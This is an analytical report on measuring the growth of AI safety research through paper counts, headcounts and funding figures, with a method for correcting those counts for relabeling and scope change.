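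*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) comes closest to separating how research is labeled from what research is done. It compares project descriptions with the resulting publications in European and American health programmes that tried to encourage research closer to patients. The funders' priorities clearly changed the projects they funded, but had a more moderate effect on the published research. This is consistent with applicants adapting their proposals more than their studies. It could also reflect how difficult patient research is, or that one paper tends to draw on several grants.

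### What small safety grants can do

On this evidence, a grant of a few hundred thousand pounds will mostly attract researchers whose work already fits the call. Many of them can apply to a broad call with their current projects by writing a new opening paragraph. Narrowing the call reduces the number of plausible applicants from neighbouring fields, but more of the money goes to the problem the funder meant to address.

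Forcing researchers to change topics also has drawbacks. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) argues that shifts away from familiar subjects could make research less influential, and it supports funding people who already work on the desired topic. Myers is more favourable to targeted calls because the scientists who applied were more productive, which might more than make up for the extra expense.

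Small grants can still pay for a minor change of topic, such as from certifying image classifiers to certifying agents, where most of the method carries over. They can also support people with no established topic to give up, such as new doctoral students. An established robotics group is a poor choice for a funder that wants research on deceptive models, unless the grant is large enough and lasts long enough for the group to build a new programme around it.

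## Counts of safety papers under narrow and broad definitions

People usually cite paper counts as evidence that AI safety has grown. Four groups have made large counts, with totals ranging from about 2,200 to about 45,000 papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers English-language AI research of every kind. Roytburg and Miller searched major conferences using a broad definition of safety, and Silva searched many of the same conferences using a narrow one. A 2026 tally of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine learning conferences, also uses a narrow definition.

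| Count | Papers searched | Definition | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Very broad | Classifier trained with the help of hand-labelled articles | About 45,000, up 312%; about 2% of AI research |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers at 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Broad | Keywords, then a language model | 2,874 with only safety keywords (2.8%), and 609 with both safety and ethics keywords |
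| Silva | 69,290 papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Narrow | Language model, in two stages | 2,182 (3.1%), rising from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025 |
| Three-conference tally | 55,794 papers, 2019–2026 | Narrow | Language model | 2,328 (4.2%), rising from 9 (0.3%) in 2019 to 999 (8.3%) in 2026 |

The tally's 2026 figure is partial, because it predates that year's NeurIPS.

Roytburg and Miller used a broad definition of safety papers but found a slightly smaller share than Silva, who used a narrow one. One reason is that their data lack the 2025 proceedings of ICML and NeurIPS, and safety papers were more common in 2025 than in any earlier year. A comparison of the two studies indicates that Roytburg and Miller's search method also missed papers.

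### The broadest count

ETO counts research on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, monitoring, the testing of deployed systems, and cooperation between people and AI. It normally leaves out research agendas and most work on public policy or privacy. By these rules, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would probably not count, although an ordinary paper on distributional shift would.

The companies with the most safety articles give an idea of how broad ETO's definition of AI safety is. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, ranks eighth in ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, with 93 articles. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten.

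According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other researchers independently judged 256 of these and agreed with the staff on 75% of them. ETO then wrote 83 simple rules, such as whether an abstract contains a certain keyword, used them to label a larger set of articles automatically, and trained the classifier on those labels. In a test against the human judgments, 73.1% of the articles the classifier selected were relevant, and it found 79.8% of the relevant ones.

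The articles the classifier wrongly includes and the ones it misses nearly cancel out. If 73.1% of the 45,000 articles it selected are relevant, that is about 33,000, and if those are 79.8% of all relevant articles, the true total is about 41,000. However, ETO took some of its test articles from conferences and workshops known for safety work. Relevant articles are rarer in AI research as a whole, so a larger share of the classifier's selections may be mistakes.

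Another weakness of the 312% growth figure is that some of the 83 rules used the year of publication. If a rule treated recent articles as more likely to be about safety, the classifier may have learned to do the same, and part of the measured growth would come from the method.

In its first count, ETO found about 30,000 safety papers over five years, as Semafor reported in April 2024. Semafor noted that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, but that the researchers chose not to limit their definition of safety to existential risk, the funder's best-known concern in AI. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced its newest figures, which cover 2019 to 2024. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. The same calculation gives about 1.84 million articles for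 all AI research, so about 3% were on safety.

For each country, the table compares growth in safety articles with growth in all AI articles, using ETO's data on both.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in safety | Growth in all AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 35% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 119% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 48% |
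| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 212% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all five countries. Its share of AI research rose fivefold in India but by only about a quarter in the United States, where many of the best-known safety organisations and funders are based. Funding and jobs for work on catastrophic risk are therefore unlikely to explain much of the growth under this definition.

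### Keywords first

Roytburg and Miller began with a list of 114 safety keywords. Some are specific, such as "reward hacking", but others, such as "testing" and "validation", appear in many machine learning abstracts. In a trial on papers the two had labelled by hand, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the others.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, screened the titles and abstracts of 11,831 papers that matched a safety or ethics keyword. It kept the 6,442 papers whose main contribution it classified as being to safety or ethics. Its instructions defined safety as ensuring that advanced AI systems are "robust, reliable, and behave as intended".

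Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them. However, all 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so the check could not show how many relevant papers the keywords had missed.

### Silva's two stages

In the first stage of Silva's count, which used no keywords, a language model read every title and abstract and put each paper in one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva instructed it to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because the second stage could remove papers but not recover any that the first had missed. The model put 3,172 papers in the safety class.

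In the second stage, a later version of the model classified safety in each of these papers as a side note, one of several equal goals, or the primary goal. Silva dropped the papers where it was a side note, which left 2,182.

To see how reliable these judgments were, Silva had a language model from another company repeat them on a sample. On whether safety was more than a side note, the two models agreed 85% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most papers pass this test, and two models that passed papers at random would often agree as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

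$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose one model passes 77 of 100 papers, the other passes 90, and they agree on 85. By chance, both would pass 0.77 × 0.90 = 69.3% of the papers and both would reject 0.23 × 0.10 = 2.3%, so $p_e$ is 0.716 and kappa is 0.134 / 0.284 = 0.47. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

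The kappa was 0.46, and Silva calls the label the study's weakest. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, and Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.79. One of the two researchers also read 34 papers on which the models disagreed and agreed with the main model on 29 of them. The label is probably reliable enough for a rough total.

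The choice between first-stage and final counts has a much larger effect on the growth rate. Silva reports that the share of safety papers was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower after the second stage than after the first in every year, and takes this as evidence that the cautious first stage did not create the trend. Safety's share grew on either measure, but the same gap in points makes a bigger proportional difference when the share is small. If the gap was 1.5 points each year, the first-stage share rose from about 2.0% in 2020 to 7.9% in 2025, which is fourfold growth, compared with thirteenfold for the final figures.

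On the same assumption, about a quarter of the first-stage safety papers from 2020 passed the second stage, compared with about four fifths of those from 2025. Safety may have become more important to the researchers, or they may have given it more space in their abstracts. A robustness paper that mentions safety only in the last sentence of its abstract would probably count as a side note, but the same paper might pass if the abstract opened with safety. Relabeling would therefore most directly affect the weakest label in the study.

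### How fast the narrow counts grew

The two narrow counts follow each other closely.

| Year | Silva, ten conferences | Tally, three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | not covered | 9 (0.3%) |
| 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
| 2026 | not covered | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS |

Both counts used DeepSeek language models, sorted papers into almost the same four classes, and included the same three conferences. They could easily share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

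The conferences' rapid growth explains little of the rise in safety papers. The tally rose from 101 safety papers in 2023 to 744 in 2025, an increase of 643. If safety had kept its 2023 share of accepted papers, there would have been about 187 in 2025, so conference growth accounts for only about 86 of the additional papers. In Chalkidis and Søgaard's broader keyword search, conference growth explains much of the rise, because safety already had a large share of papers in 2022.

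Broad counts usually grow by a smaller percentage because they start with more older work. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counts 992 "responsible AI" papers at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 28.8%. Silva's count more than tripled over the same period. It also gained more papers, 420 compared with 286, so the larger base of the Stanford count can't fully explain its slower growth. The two counts must also differ in subject or in their choice of conferences.

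### The same papers under two definitions

Silva compared the broad and narrow definitions directly by matching papers with Roytburg and Miller's collection by title. This produced 4,317 matches, of which Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 as safety. Silva's first stage sorted those 1,882 as follows:

| Silva's class | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
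| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% | 583 |
| Safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

The studies agree much more about ethics papers: Silva also classified as ethics 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had. They disagree most about papers from machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS.

The 27.3% figure is probably too high for the narrow definition, because it is based on first-stage labels. If the matched papers passed the second stage at the same rate as Silva's safety papers in general, about 19% would remain. A narrow count would therefore probably be around three quarters to four fifths smaller than a broad conference count.

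Much of the narrow set, though, appears to fall outside the broad one. Of the 3,172 papers that Silva's first stage classified as safety, only about 680 were matched to papers in any of Roytburg and Miller's categories, including ethics and explainability. The missing 2025 proceedings and papers that failed to match by title account for part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably due to the keywords, since an abstract about a model hiding its intentions can easily contain none of the 114. People who cite these studies as "broad" and "narrow" counts of the same field may therefore be referring to largely different papers.

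### One step narrower

Even the narrow counts consist mostly of papers on topics loosely connected to catastrophe. The table shows the six largest subfields in Silva's count, followed by five that are more directly about dangerous behaviour or capabilities.

| Main subfield | Silva (2,182 papers) | Tally (2,328 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 657 |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training | 398 | 457 |
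| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 298 |
| Safeguards | 124 | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 164 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 55 |
| Model organisms | 3 | 5 |
| Control | 2 | 9 |
| Biorisk | 1 | 3 |

"Control" here means methods for using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. "Model organisms" are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. Silva counts 28 papers on control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biorisk, or 31 with model organisms included, which is 1.4% of the total. The tally has 106 papers in the same five subfields, or 4.6%.

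The tally's figure is probably higher partly because it covers later papers. More than 40% of its safety papers are from 2026, and these conferences had almost no research on deception and dangerous capabilities in the early years. Silva also left out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test for dangerous capabilities might well appear.

Both figures underestimate the amount of catastrophic-risk work because they count each paper by its main subfield. The experiment that used probes to detect a hidden backdoor would probably be classified as interpretability, and a study of debate between AI systems as scalable oversight. Including all work on scalable oversight, monitoring, third-party auditing and agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) raises Silva's figure to 212 papers, or 9.7%. The same change raises the tally's figure to 350, or 15%, although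 the tally has no auditing category. Some of those papers have little to do with catastrophe, so the true share at these conferences is probably between the low and high figures.

Silva's "narrow" definition is also fairly broad on interpretability. Work counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models reason or represent information, even if it uses a toy model. A study of how a translation system represents grammar could qualify.

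Between 2020 and 2025, interpretability's share of Silva's safety papers fell, while the share on attacking models, training them to behave and building safeguards rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, which includes some of the oldest questions about advanced AI, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The number of agent foundations papers rose slightly, from about six to eight, but almost all the growth was in other topics.

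### Work that never reaches a conference

Conference counts leave out much of the work most directly about catastrophe. SecureBio publishes its test results in reports, Anthropic and OpenAI publish theirs in system cards, and many researchers post results on forums or company websites. Silva and the tally also exclude workshops and preprints. A small share of conference papers about catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that few people work on it.

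Databases also miss papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Most of their data came from OpenAlex, a large open research database, but it contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites. Their data still seem to lack the main InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations.

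The study found 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability", a broad category that includes harm from products already in use. Many papers had authors from several institutions, so the study divided credit for each paper according to each institution's share of the authors. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'.

Strauss and colleagues give a raw total of 9,439 generative AI papers, but their figures for companies and universities add up to 8,261. The difference is exactly the number of safety papers, 1,178, so they may have counted those papers twice. If so, the share of safety papers in the raw data would be 14% instead of 12%.

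Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while universities did nearly all the work on ethics and bias. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. A count that misses company publications may therefore be only slightly too low but give a badly wrong picture of which research other people use.

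Companies never publish some of their research. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may be holding back results for competitive reasons. If those results include safety research, recent counts miss some of it.

Counting only conference papers can also make growth look faster than it was. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, for example, shared most of their early results outside the main conferences. Suppose a group wrote ten forum posts in 2021 and now publishes the same amount of research as ten conference papers a year. A conference count would show growth from zero to ten. This error inflates the same growth figure as relabeling does, but here the work was about safety all along.

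### Who wrote the additional papers

The three-conference tally includes a check on who produced the safety papers. Its compilers took each paper with available text and searched the first page and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was a real affiliation or credit rather than a passing mention.

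In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a known connection to the tracked organisations or funders. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The number of connected papers grew 30-fold, but the number without a known connection rose from 4 to 804, which accounted for about 85% of the total increase.

The percentage for 2019 is unreliable because there were so few papers, but the totals for the whole period show the same pattern. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a connection. Excluding 2026, the count is about 450 of 1,350, or a third. That leaves about 150 of 950 for 2026, or 16%, which is about half the average for earlier years.

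All these figures are lower bounds because the list does not include every safety organisation and the search could miss a credit in an appendix. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations with organisations on the list. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%, so missed affiliations alone can't explain the fall.

Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. They led fewer than that, because their staff often join or supervise projects at other institutions. MATS, which trains new safety researchers, led 48 papers, the most of any programme. Open Philanthropy is the most common charitable funder, credited in 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund, credited in 10.

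The lack of a connection is not evidence that the 804 unconnected papers from 2026 are relabeled work. A doctoral student who begins with a thesis on deceptive models is new to the field, even if her university pays for everything. A robustness group that turns to jailbreaks has redirected its research, even without a safety grant. A connection to the list also doesn't show that a paper is about safety, because a large AI company can publish a paper about ordinary product quality. The check does show that specialist organisations did not write or fund most of the new papers. Most of the growth comes from researchers whose earlier work and motives the tally does not record.

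### What a fixed definition leaves open

Each narrow count applies the same rules to every year, so the simplest kind of scope change, a change in the counting rules, can't explain differences between years. The remaining explanations are relabeling, redirection and new entry.

A fixed rule can still reclassify a field when the technology changes. For example, Silva's rule reclassifies adversarial robustness work when researchers move from vision models to language models. ETO found that articles on large language models increased by 886% between 2019 and 2024, so such reclassification has probably happened often.

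The classifiers also use little more than titles and abstracts, which are the easiest parts of a paper to change. For example, two groups might both have published papers on unreliable image captions in 2021. By 2025, one might still be running the same experiments but describing them in its abstract as work on "misaligned vision-language models". The other might have stopped working on captions and started testing whether a model hides what it sees in an image when it has a reason to deceive the user. Both abstracts would mention misalignment in a capable model and describe a method for detecting it. A language model could reasonably classify safety as the primary goal of both papers, and both would count toward the 2025 total.

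## Counts of people and money

Counts of people and money should be less affected by relabeling than counts of papers, because rewriting an abstract doesn't add a researcher to the field. But they still depend on decisions about which organisations and grants to include, and changes in those decisions can look like growth.

### From 400 people to 1,100

The AI safety field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, according to a public headcount, with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as governance. Two half-time workers count as one full-time equivalent. The same compiler's September 2025 update estimated about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical. By these counts, technical staff doubled and non-technical staff grew fivefold in three years.

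Both counts start from a list of organisations. The compiler looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then guessed how many people there worked on safety. For the 2025 version, the compiler estimated totals for earlier years by assuming that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025.

That assumption makes it easy to work out what the 2025 list implies for 2022, by adding up the organisations that already existed then.

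| | 2022, as estimated that year | 2022, on the 2025 list | 2025 | Growth as published | Growth on one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 406 | 620 | about 100% | 53% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 294 | 489 | about 400% | 66% |
| Total | 400 | 700 | 1,109 | about 175% | 58% |

On a single list, technical staff grew by about half and non-technical staff by about two thirds. Most of the apparent fivefold growth in non-technical work is scope change. (The technical list contains one organisation, Apart Research, twice, at 10 and 40 FTEs. Dropping either entry leaves the growth between 54% and 60%.)

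The 2022 count covered 20 technical organisations. The 2025 list has 39 organisations, research groups and individuals who were already active in 2022. The compiler also credited some of the same organisations with more people. In 2022 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, had 21 fellows, many of whom also worked elsewhere. After some argument, the compiler counted four full-time equivalents (FTEs) of safety work there. In the 2025 list, the compiler credited the centre with 25.

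The recalculated figures for 2022 are too high, however, because most organisations have hired since then. The 2025 list has 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010, but the original count had only 10 there in 2022. Someone who was in the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people did research on existential risk from AI that year. The list implies about 50, and the compiler agreed this was too many.

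If every technical organisation had instead started with one person and hired at a steady rate, the 2022 total would be about 160, and technical staff would have nearly quadrupled by 2025. That 2022 total is too low, because the original count had already found about 200 people at half as many organisations. By 2025, technical staff had probably grown to between 1.5 and 2 times their 2022 number, and non-technical staff to between about 1.7 and 5 times theirs.

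The 2022 technical estimate also included about 80 independent researchers, academics and people in training programmes, most of whom the 2025 list does not cover. Leaving them out makes growth look slower, so the technical headcount may have slightly more than doubled.

Even a doubling of staff at the listed organisations is slow compared with the growth in papers. Silva's narrow count of conference papers rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025 alone. Unless those staff became several times more productive, other people must have written most of the new papers, which agrees with the three-conference tally's finding on affiliations.

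Google Scholar profiles give a rough idea of how fast the label spread. Researchers choose their own subject tags there, and the number using "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. Many of them may be new to the subject or have moved to it from other research. But a scholar of technology regulation could add the tag without changing their research, so the increase is a poor measure of how much governance work there is.

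### Who belongs on the list

A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre objected to the list's count of 25 FTEs there. The centre covers ethics and the humanities as well as governance, and he guessed that about a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of transformative AI, which would leave about six FTEs. He expected similar corrections for other broad organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, listed at 15. The figure for the AI Now Institute, also 15, may need correcting too, since it mostly studies the power of technology companies and the harm their existing systems do.

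The 2022 count defined safety as work to reduce existential risk and explicitly excluded AI bias and the safety of self-driving cars. Under that definition, much of the work at Ada, AI Now and the Leverhulme Centre would not qualify. Removing all of Ada and AI Now and three quarters of the Leverhulme Centre lowers the 2025 non-technical total from 489 to 440. It also raises growth since 2022 from 66% to 80%, because all three organisations existed in both years.

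An academic who works on technical safety made the opposite complaint, that the list leaves out many people who do safety research without calling it that or belonging to a safety organisation. He said it also seemed to miss Chinese research institutes and American university programmes on "responsible AI". He expected the people left out to outnumber the staff at safety organisations who do other work, and proposed describing the total as the number of people working at AI safety organisations.

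The compiler accepted the point. A language-model researcher who splits her week evenly between alignment methods and ordinary benchmarks adds nothing to the total, though she should add 0.5 by the definition of an FTE.

Including unlisted academics would make the field larger but could make its growth slower. If 300 of them did technical safety work in both years, the technical total would rise from 706 to 920, or 30%. If most of them had started after 2022, growth would be much faster than the 53% calculated without them. The list doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

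Another critic noticed that the estimates for past years keep rising. The estimate of technical staff in 2016 rose from below 50 in the 2022 version to above 100 in the 2025 version. If the compiler always discovers people years late, today's total could be too low by 50% to 100%. But part of the increase comes from the switch to constant staff numbers, so it is weak evidence about how many people are missing from today's total.

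In 2022, the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. The estimate relied on a public database that, according to one critic, omitted several well-known researchers and whole organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI. The interval contains both the 2022 figure of 400 and the 2025 figure of 1,100, so it doesn't help measure the growth between them.

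Training programmes can also inflate a count of people. By one forecast, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the field's 2025 headcount. If a typical fellowship lasts three months, these fellows will supply only 500 to 625 full-time equivalents that year, and some will leave the field afterwards.

### Counting by research agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field by what people work on instead of where they work. Arb Research, a consultancy, defines safety as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects. It leaves out policy and misuse, so it is narrower in subject than the list of organisations. For most agendas it gives a range of FTEs:

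| Agenda | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models according to their outputs) | more than 500, "in some sense" |
| Safeguards, such as classifiers and monitors | 100 or more |
| Reverse-engineering a model's computations | 100–200 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Control of models that may be hostile | 5–50 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 |
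| Formal theory of how advanced agents will behave | 1–10 |

These figures are rough guesses. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Some ranges span a factor of ten.

Iterative alignment, the largest entry, is the work of post-training teams at AI companies, and it includes the preference training that makes chatbots useful as well as harmless. Adding more than 500 such people to the 620 technical FTEs on the list of organisations would nearly double the size of the field, although their employers would need most of them anyway to finish a product. Some work in this category, such as training models to admit to hidden objectives, addresses serious failures, so excluding the whole category would also be wrong.

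Adding up the ranges can count people more than once, because one person can work on several agendas. The ranges for the 14 interpretability agendas sum to between 384 and 934 FTEs, while the organisations that the 2025 list classes under interpretability have 122. Part of the gap arises because the list puts DeepMind's interpretability team under another heading and omits many university groups. But part of it must come from double counting. Arb Research names the same ten people under "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability, and gives both agendas 30 to 60 FTEs.

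Arb's separate *Methodology* page estimates that the field grows around 20% a year. Over three years that compounds to 73%, which is within the range of 50% to 100%. Counts also depend on how hard the counter looks. Arb's review grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, and Arb explains, "We looked harder and the field has grown." Growth of 20% alone would have raised the number of links to only about 360.

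### Safety staff at the large companies

The 2025 list's figures for AI companies surprised readers most. It gives Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers, DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, but one commenter believed that DeepMind's team alone had more than 40. The compiler counted only teams that seemed to work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and admitted that this could miss many staff who did so part of the time.

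Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gave a much higher number. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI.

The 2025 list has 105 people at the same companies, counting governance staff at OpenAI and DeepMind. Replacing that figure with Olson's 373 would raise the field's total from 1,109 to 1,377, an increase of almost a quarter. Companies may have hired some safety staff in the six months between the counts, but hiring is unlikely to explain a rise at OpenAI from 25 to 200.

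A difference in definition is more likely. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define safety staff, and that alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. Olson's concerns include factual errors and effects on users' mental health, so she had no reason to count only people working on catastrophic risks.

The companies' own team structures show how much a broad count could take in:

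- Anthropic's safety teams, as Arb Research lists them, include Trust and Safety, Safeguards, Societal Impacts and Model Welfare, alongside teams for interpretability, control and testing alignment methods.
- At Google DeepMind, a team called Mitigations bans accounts and trains models to refuse requests. Others work on loss of control and on overseeing systems that people find hard to check.
- OpenAI's Safety Systems group includes robustness and "trustworthy AI". Its Preparedness team deals with severe risks.
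- xAI's safety teams are nominally about misuse.
- Meta describes safety as "integrated into" its capabilities research, which makes a separate headcount almost meaningless.

Even a complete staff directory would not show how much of this work is about catastrophic risk, because a person who bans abusive accounts may deal with spam one day and someone asking about pathogens the next. The directory would at least separate account enforcement from research on models that deceive their developers.

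The percentage of a company's staff who work on safety also depends on how many other people it employs. Arb Research estimates that this share is below 5% at every large company it assessed, and below 1% at one. If a company with 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees hires 2,000 salespeople, its safety share falls from 5% to 2.5% without any loss of safety work. The percentage is useful for judging a company's priorities, but not for telling whether its safety research grew.

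Computing power is a useful second measure because experiments on large models need it. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic lists the allocation of computing as one of three things the public should be able to track, and says it plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data.

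The 6% is not directly comparable with Olson's 3.4%, because research computing excludes the machines that serve customers, whereas a company's workforce includes its sales and legal departments. The 6% also covers only one week, and a single large training run could change it. Repeated measurements with a fixed definition of safety would be much more informative.

### Philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risk

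Charitable money is the easiest to separate, because a few funders who care about existential risk provide most of it. In 2023 three of them gave about $80 million for AI safety:

| Funder | Estimated AI safety grants in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million |

The funders also give to one another. Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million that year, so adding up the funders' gross totals risks counting the same money twice.

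The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, allocated about $34.3 million in 2025, of which between $28.2 million and $30.6 million went to AI. The lower figure covers only organisations that clearly work mainly on AI, and the higher one adds the full grants of organisations that also work on something else. Either way, the fund's AI spending was about the same as in 2023, although there were many more papers on AI safety. Several earlier grantees had recently moved from other subjects to AI, so some of this money paid for existing organisations to redirect their work.

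Grant databases can also make spending look erratic. In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded a five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. Counting grants by award date puts all $11 million in 2021, although the centre would spend about $2.2 million a year. If there is no similar grant the next year, the total falls even if nobody's budget has changed.

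A single donation can also distort the total. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021. That is nearly twice the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety since 2017, according to a tally last updated in January 2025. The tally's compiler left the donation out of the yearly totals, which is reasonable for measuring activity because an endowment gift pays for research only when the recipient spends it.

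The FTX Future Fund awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, went bankrupt that November, and some of the projects may never have received their grants. A chart that includes the full amount may therefore overstate spending in 2022 and understate the growth that followed.

Even these funders' totals are an upper limit on what they spent on catastrophic-risk work, because the totals include grants such as Open Philanthropy's $5 million for the National Science Foundation's safety programme.

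### Company and government money

Companies rarely publish a safety budget, so outsiders estimate one from staff numbers. One estimate from around 2023 was based on the size of each company's safety team times the typical salary, doubled to cover benefits, offices and computing. The figures used for Anthropic were 10 to 40 people at a total cost of $600,000 each. Estimated safety spending at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, totaled about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

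Estimated company spending depends almost entirely on who counts as safety staff. At the same estimate's rates of $400,000 to $600,000 per person, Olson's 373 people would cost between $149 million and $224 million a year. A chart that used the first estimate for 2023 and the second for 2026 would show company spending rising about five- to sevenfold, but much of that increase would come from the broader definition of safety staff. Both estimates could also be far too low, because the doubling rule came from nonprofits' accounts and a company's experiments may need much more computing.

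Company grants to outsiders are easier to classify, because companies state what the money is for in their calls for proposals. In late 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million for technical safety research, including interpretability and ways for weaker supervisors to oversee stronger models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced another $10 million fund, mainly for red-teaming and evaluation. OpenAI's grants are more closely related to catastrophic risk than the Forum's fund, which could also pay for ordinary product testing.

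Government totals are even broader and include more than the safety institutes' budgets. In 2022 Britain's main research funder announced £117 million for centres to train doctoral students in AI. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" was one priority, alongside health, agriculture, defence and the creative industries. Someone compiling safety budgets could plausibly count all of that money, a small part of it or none.

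Totals that include American government grants also risk double counting. The budget of the National Science Foundation's programme includes $5 million from Open Philanthropy, so adding the full budget to Open Philanthropy's grants counts that money twice.

Estimates vary most for university research. One model of how much academic funding contributes to reducing risks from advanced AI gave a lower bound of $220,000 a year, which included only academics connected to effective altruism. The upper bound, $64 million, was nearly 300 times as high and also included other academics. The person who compiled the model settled on about $1 million a year, not counting the National Science Foundation programme. An estimate can count a professor's ordinary grant for work on robustness or safe reinforcement learning at its full value or not at all.

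## How to correct a count for relabeling

To find out how much of a count's growth is real, split the change between two years into the four sources of growth from the start:

$$N_1 - N_0 = S + L + R + E$$

$N_0$ is the earlier count and $N_1$ is the later one. Of the extra papers, $S$ come from scope change, $L$ from relabeling, $R$ from redirection and $E$ from new entry. If researchers who already worked on safety publish more than before, those additional papers can also go under $E$ because they are new work too.

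Only $R$ and $E$ add work, and much of that work may have little to do with catastrophe. The amount of catastrophic-risk work is

$$W = \sum_i t_i r_i$$

where $t_i$ is the working time that went into paper $i$, in full-time equivalents (FTEs), and $r_i$ is its relevance weight, the share of the paper that counts as catastrophic-risk work. A paper that took half a person-year and has a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.2 FTE. The same formula works for people. If a headcount already lists a half-time researcher as 0.5 FTE, the weight should apply only to that half, or the correction discounts her twice.

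In an invented example, a yearly count of safety papers rises from 100 to 500. The low case assumes a lot of scope change and relabeling, and the high case assumes little.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Published count in the later year | 500 | 500 |
| Without papers that the earlier year's rules would exclude | 380 | 450 |
| Without relabeled papers | 240 | 400 |
| Multiplied by an average relevance weight of 0.25 or 0.5 | 60 | 200 |
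| The earlier year's 100 papers, with the same weight | 25 | 50 |
| Corrected growth | 2.4-fold | 4-fold |

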